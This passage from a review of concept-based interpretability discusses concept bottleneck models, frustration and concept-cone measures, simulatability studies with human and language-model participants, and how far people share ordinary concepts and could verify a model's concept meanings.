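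### Headlines, gulls and terns

They also tested the score on two real tasks. In each, they chose three concepts whose correlations formed a frustrated triplet, then trained one bottleneck with two of the concepts and another with all three. If the missing concept causes the frustration, adding it should reduce the score of the other two.

The first task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment were the known concepts, and the third concept, sentiment intensity, increased with both. The second task was to distinguish gulls from terns in 887 CUB photographs. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together, but a solid wing pattern was positively correlated with white upperparts and negatively correlated with a gull-like shape.

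In both tasks, the score for the two shared concepts was lower in the bottleneck that had all three concepts (p = 0.0488), while the Euclidean version showed no difference. This evidence is only just significant, because each test used ten pairs of models and 0.0488 is the highest p-value below 0.05 that the test can give for ten pairs. The pairs also aren't independent, because any two training sets in tenfold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their data.

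The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance, so the experiments test whether adding it reduces frustration. They don't show whether someone could use the score to discover a concept nobody had thought of. The score can single out an unsupervised direction, but a person would still have to name it. For the headlines, even the "human" concepts came from another model, a sentiment classifier.

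### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) also compares bottleneck concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder, but does so to judge the autoencoder, using the human concepts as a partial reference. Different training settings can produce very different features that reconstruct the activations equally well. If combining a few features recovers concepts that people already use, this is some evidence that the features are meaningful.

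The concept cone of a set of directions D₁, …, D_c contains every vector of the form

α₁D₁ + … + α_cD_c, with every α at least 0

For example, the cone generated by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains all vectors without negative entries. It contains a human concept with the direction (1, 2), which is one part of the first direction plus two parts of the second, but not a concept with the direction (1, −1). According to Rocchi and colleagues' containment hypothesis, a good autoencoder's cone should contain the human concepts, at least approximately. They expect it to contain much else too, since a bottleneck has only a short list of concepts.

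Containment is easy to achieve with many features. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart generate the whole plane, so any concept in the plane would pass the containment test. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure how few features are enough to recover a concept, and report that an intermediate level of sparsity worked best.

Parisini and colleagues criticise Euclidean comparisons of this kind for ignoring the task and assuming the known concepts are independent. The two methods also detect different problems. Suppose an autoencoder has three features spaced 120 degrees apart, and two of them match the known concepts exactly. Each known concept is in the cone and needs only one feature, so the autoencoder passes Rocchi and colleagues' test perfectly. But with the two gradients used earlier, the third feature frustrates the pair with a score of 0.25, which suggests the human list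 is missing a concept.

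## Whether aligned concepts help people understand a model

Alignment scores compare a model's variables with annotations. Nobody has to read an explanation to compute them, so they can't show whether readers understand the model any better. Yet Marconato and colleagues define their problem as learning representations that a machine and a particular person can use to communicate. Testing whether alignment achieves this requires experiments with people.

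### Predicting what the model will do

The usual experiment measures simulatability, which here means how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of it. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, divide it into three phases:

1. The participant reads a description of the task, with or without a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. The participant sees examples with the model's predictions, with or without the concepts behind each one.
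3. The participant predicts the model's output for new examples, without any explanations.

The score is the share of new examples for which the participant's answer matches the model's. If the model wrongly labels a red van "positive", then "positive" is the right answer. A control group answers without seeing explanations, because people can often predict a good model's output by doing the task themselves.

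The last phase omits explanations because they can reveal the answer. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), by contrast, participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets unaided, then predicted the model's output with an explanation shown. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, so participants could pick the class with the larger total without understanding any of the concepts.

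A harder test is to predict how the output would change if the input changed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people and language models on such predictions, but the explanations are a model's own verbal accounts of its behaviour rather than lists of concepts.

Questions about changes are especially important for concept explanations. Participants who have seen only red sports cars and blue vans will correctly predict the labels of similar photographs even if the variable named "red" tracks body type. A prediction test that uses only familiar kinds of image could therefore miss a difference that alignment makes.

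### Neither sufficient nor strictly necessary

Marconato and colleagues don't treat alignment as sufficient for understanding, because people who are inattentive or overloaded can fail to understand even a well-aligned explanation. They consider how an explanation is presented about as important as its content, but leave interface design to others.

They give two reasons why alignment need not be perfect. First, slight differences in meaning are unlikely to affect communication much. Second, only the concepts that appear in explanations need to be aligned, and perhaps only for the values that appear there. Formally, the definition then applies to only some of the combinations of factors that can occur.

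This restriction can fail to rule out a misnamed concept. If only red sports cars and blue vans count, a variable that tracks body type satisfies condition D1 for redness, because no permitted change alters color without also altering body type. The restricted set has to include the cases a reader will want to reason about, which may include some the model has not seen.

Marconato and colleagues cite *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) for the claim about slight differences. That study measured how much its participants disagreed and whether they knew it, but the participants never had to communicate with each other.

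### How far people share ordinary concepts

Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people online in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person was assigned one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question was asked twice. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

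People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, but this figure is hard to interpret. With only two possible answers, pairs of people in a large group must agree about half the time or more on average, yet the researchers report values as low as 33%. They presumably calculated something other than simple agreement between all pairs.

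Their main analysis doesn't depend on that figure. It sorts people into groups whose members answer alike, allowing for each person's inconsistency, and favours fewer groups unless more are needed to fit the data. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The estimated chance that two random people had the same concept was between about 14% and 70% for animals, and 13% and 33% for politicians.

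A second experiment gave similar results with a different task. One thousand people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two animals or two politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues note that some of this disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

Participants also misjudged how many people shared their view. When actual agreement was anywhere from almost zero to about 80%, they expected roughly two-thirds of people to agree with them. Even those who were almost alone in their answer usually thought they were in the majority.

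These results don't show that people would disagree about a model's concepts to the same extent. Two people can differ on whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call the same birds finches, so an aligned "finch" detector could be useful to both. However, *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reports that earlier studies also found low agreement about which things fall under a concept and, even among experts, about what defines it.

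The overconfidence may matter more than the disagreement, because people who know that "graceful" is a matter of opinion may check what the word stands for in the model. Those who assume that most people share their meaning have little reason to check, and a familiar name on a machine concept encourages that assumption.

### How many concepts a reader can use

The most direct evidence about overload comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They recruited 125 people online to predict which of four scenes, such as a bedroom, a model would assign to a photograph. The explanation for each scene was a weighted sum of concepts, for example +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and the interface calculated a score for each scene. One group saw example images instead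 of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

All four groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but concepts had little or no advantage over examples. The largest gap was 4.8 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points if the groups were about equal in size.

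For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues derived each prediction from the concepts a participant ticked, taking the scene with the highest score. They used only photographs for which the annotators' labels led to the model's actual output, so anyone who ticked exactly what the annotators had marked would have scored 100%. Every error therefore came from a difference between the participant's ticks and the annotations.

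With eight concepts, such differences made 35% of the predictions wrong. This suggests that readers need to agree with the concept values behind an explanation to predict a model's output from it. It doesn't show how many of the errors arose because people understood a concept differently. A participant might have overlooked a lamp, had a different idea of what counts as a lamp, or correctly noticed one that the annotator missed.

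The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on what participants said they preferred. When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Recognition got worse as the list grew, but it didn't drop suddenly at 32, and the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed. Still, bottleneck models for birds commonly use 112 attributes, far more than most of these participants wanted.

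### Language models in place of readers

Experiments with people are expensive, so Poché and colleagues used language models as the participants. Their main simulator, GPT-4o-mini, had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a biography. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had applied simulatability to concept explanations before, although Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment comes close.

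When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference to the simulator's predictions, apparently because it did the task itself without using the concepts. When the researchers replaced names like "Surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly improved its predictions. Matrix factorisation gave the most useful concepts overall, while two other extraction methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, were less helpful than no explanation.

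The experiment also compared two ways of presenting a concept. One showed the five words that activated it most strongly. The other showed a label from a list proposed by a more capable language model, using the label whose example sentences activated the concept most. The five words worked better overall, and on one set of film reviews the labels did worse than no explanation. This may be because the method gives every concept the best available label even when none fits well, while a list of words lets readers judge for themselves.

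Two other language models produced similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) gave language models the similarity task from Marti and colleagues' study and found that alignment, here meaning the tuning of a language model's behaviour, reduces their conceptual diversity. This is another reason for doubt, because a simulator with less varied concepts than real readers can't show how many of them would misunderstand a word.

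### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no study that varies and measures alignment, then tests how well people understand the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of concepts, and Poché and colleagues varied the method used to extract them. Either change might affect alignment, but neither study measured alignment.

A suitable experiment could use two bottleneck models with the same label accuracy, label predictor and displayed names. In one model, "red" would respond only to paint, with an EMPIDA close to zero. In the other, it would respond to a blend of paint and body type. Participants would study explanations from one of the models and then predict its output for red vans and blue sports cars. They would also label some photographs, to check that their idea of red matched the factor used to measure alignment. Repeating the experiment with blends of different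 strengths would show how much misalignment participants can tolerate.

If participants see enough varied examples in the learning phase, they may work out that "red" partly means "sports body", just as a listener can learn to work out the result of a coin toss from a friend who always misreports it. Their predictions would then be good even though the name was misleading. A short learning phase is closer to the situation of a user who assumes the name is accurate.

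A simpler version needs only one model. Half the participants would see explanations with the correct names, and half would see the same explanations with two names swapped. Since the values and weights would be identical, any difference in the participants' predictions would come from the names. This would test only completely wrong names, but it would establish whether readers rely on names at all.

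### The doctor's words and the patient's

Even a successful experiment's results would apply only to people like its participants. Suppose a model describes a biopsy using two variables, the tumour's grade and whether it is intraepithelial (confined to the layer of cells lining an organ). A pathologist has a concept for each. A patient may have only the concept "serious", which depends on both. So the model can be aligned with the pathologist's concepts but not with the patient's.

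The developer could calculate "serious" from the two medical variables and show that to the patient, but nobody can recover the grade from "serious". A vocabulary that suits the patient may also be too coarse to predict the model's treatment recommendations, because these may differ for two equally serious tumours. The pathologist can correct a concept by entering the right grade, while the patient has no value to enter.

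To measure or train for alignment with a particular reader, one needs that reader's labels. Marconato and colleagues consider several ways of reducing the cost:

- Crowd workers can label everyday objects, but not medical images or other material that takes expertise.
- Online sources and language models are cheap, but they may omit a necessary concept or mix several people's meanings.
- A developer can train on such generic labels first and then adjust the model with a few personal ones. This works if the generic labels contain most of the information needed to recover the reader's concepts.
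- The model can ask the reader only about the concepts that are least aligned. But no one yet knows how to estimate alignment without a full set of labels, so it is unclear how the model would choose.

Borrowed labels can greatly affect what a model learns. Ramaswamy and colleagues built concept activation vectors for the same 32 words from two photograph collections. The two vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although each worked well for detecting its concept in its own collection. This suggests that a concept learned from one collection may behave differently on another, but it doesn't prove that the vectors differ in meaning, because many directions can separate the same photographs.

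Ramaswamy and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how long readers would take to label photographs with their own concepts. At its participants' pace, which included time for the prediction task, labelling 1,000 photographs would take almost 5 hours for 8 concepts and almost 13 hours for 32. Much less labelling is needed if the model's variables already correspond one to one to the reader's concepts. Under favourable assumptions, Fokkema and colleagues' method then requires 130 examples for ten concepts, which would take less than an hour to label. Real labels would probably be noisier than those assumptions allow.

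### Showing the reader what a word covers

A developer can show the reader what the model counts as an example of each concept, instead of collecting the reader's labels in advance. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with prototypes, which are small pictures learned from the training data. The model cuts an image into parts, matches each part with the most similar prototype, and gives the part that prototype's list of concepts. The label predictor then uses the concepts as in any other concept bottleneck model.

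A table displays every prototype next to its concepts, so the reader can look up what a word covers. If only prototypes 1 and 2 have the concept "red", the model's definition is

red = looks like prototype 1 or looks like prototype 2

Two steps in training make the pictures more trustworthy. The model computes each prototype's internal code from its picture, so the code can contain only what is in the picture. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part.

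A reader who disagrees with a row can change its concepts, delete it or add a new picture. To test this, the researchers trained models on images of coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, so that some prototypes showed one digit but had the label of another. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. On bird images, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck. On celebrity faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary bottleneck.

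The table doesn't fully define a word, because what "looks like" means still depends on the encoder. Marconato and colleagues had criticised earlier prototype models on this point. After the model is trained on the two vehicle collections, its table might contain a red sports car labelled "red" and a blue van labelled "not red". A reader would approve both rows, but a red van could match either prototype, depending on whether the encoder gives more weight to colour or shape. The reader could find out by adding a picture of a red van and seeing which concepts the model assigns to it, which amounts to a small world intervention.

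Colamonaco and colleagues ask whether people can verify alignment by inspecting the table. Their main evidence is a set of example rows with easily recognised concepts, and their main experiments had no participants. They acknowledge that more prototypes improve accuracy but give the reader more to check, so overload could limit this method too.

### Settling a meaning during the task

To check a table, the reader must already know what the word should mean. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, argue that people construct much of a concept's meaning for the task at hand. In their example, a person asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person imagines bold shapes and little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable reading of the request.

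A frame describes how the user or the system interprets a request. It contains the attributes that matter, such as colour and amount of text, and their preferred values. It also includes dependencies between attributes, constraints and priorities. On this account, misalignment is any difference between the two frames that matters for the task. Comparing frames helps diagnose misunderstandings. For example, a user who says "make it less childish" could mean the colours, the pictures or the typeface, and a system that guesses wrong may change something the user liked. If the system displays its frame, the user can add "amount of text" as a missing attribute or put readability first.

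Under this account, a model can't be permanently aligned with a reader, because the reader's concept may change with the next task. As in Marconato and colleagues' framework, the agreement only has to be good enough for the purpose. But Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that the displayed frame reflects the system's internal state. The user's frame could therefore match the displayed one even if it has little to do with how the system produces the poster, which would be a failure of faithfulness.

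The researchers developed the framework from a literature review, an analysis of existing systems and more than 200 hours of discussion among themselves. They illustrate it with worked examples and don't list a study with participants among their contributions.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) also treats concepts as open to revision, as when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. It represents an agent's experience and concepts as strings of bits. Concepts must fit together so that a short program can recover any missing piece from the others. For example, if the third of three bits is the XOR of the first two, any two of them determine the third. New experience is added to the concept that can describe it most briefly, so concepts can grow, shrink, split or merge.

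To share a concept, one agent sends a small "seed", such as a few examples, and the other reconstructs the rest from its own experience. Someone who has never seen an avocado needs only a few examples to recognise others. A shorter seed requires the receiver to do more work and to have similar experience, so "horse" is hard to explain where there are no horses. Similarly, a pathologist could explain "intraepithelial" to a colleague with one slide, but would need much longer with a patient.

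Hu's contributions are all formal, and no program can exactly compute the theory's measure of description length, so any application would need approximations. Marti and colleagues' participants all lived in the same country and had probably met the same common animals, yet for most of the words they fell into several groups with different concepts. These results suggest that a test on people should check whether a seed that one person considers sufficient leads someone else to a different concept, since neither of them would be likely to notice.
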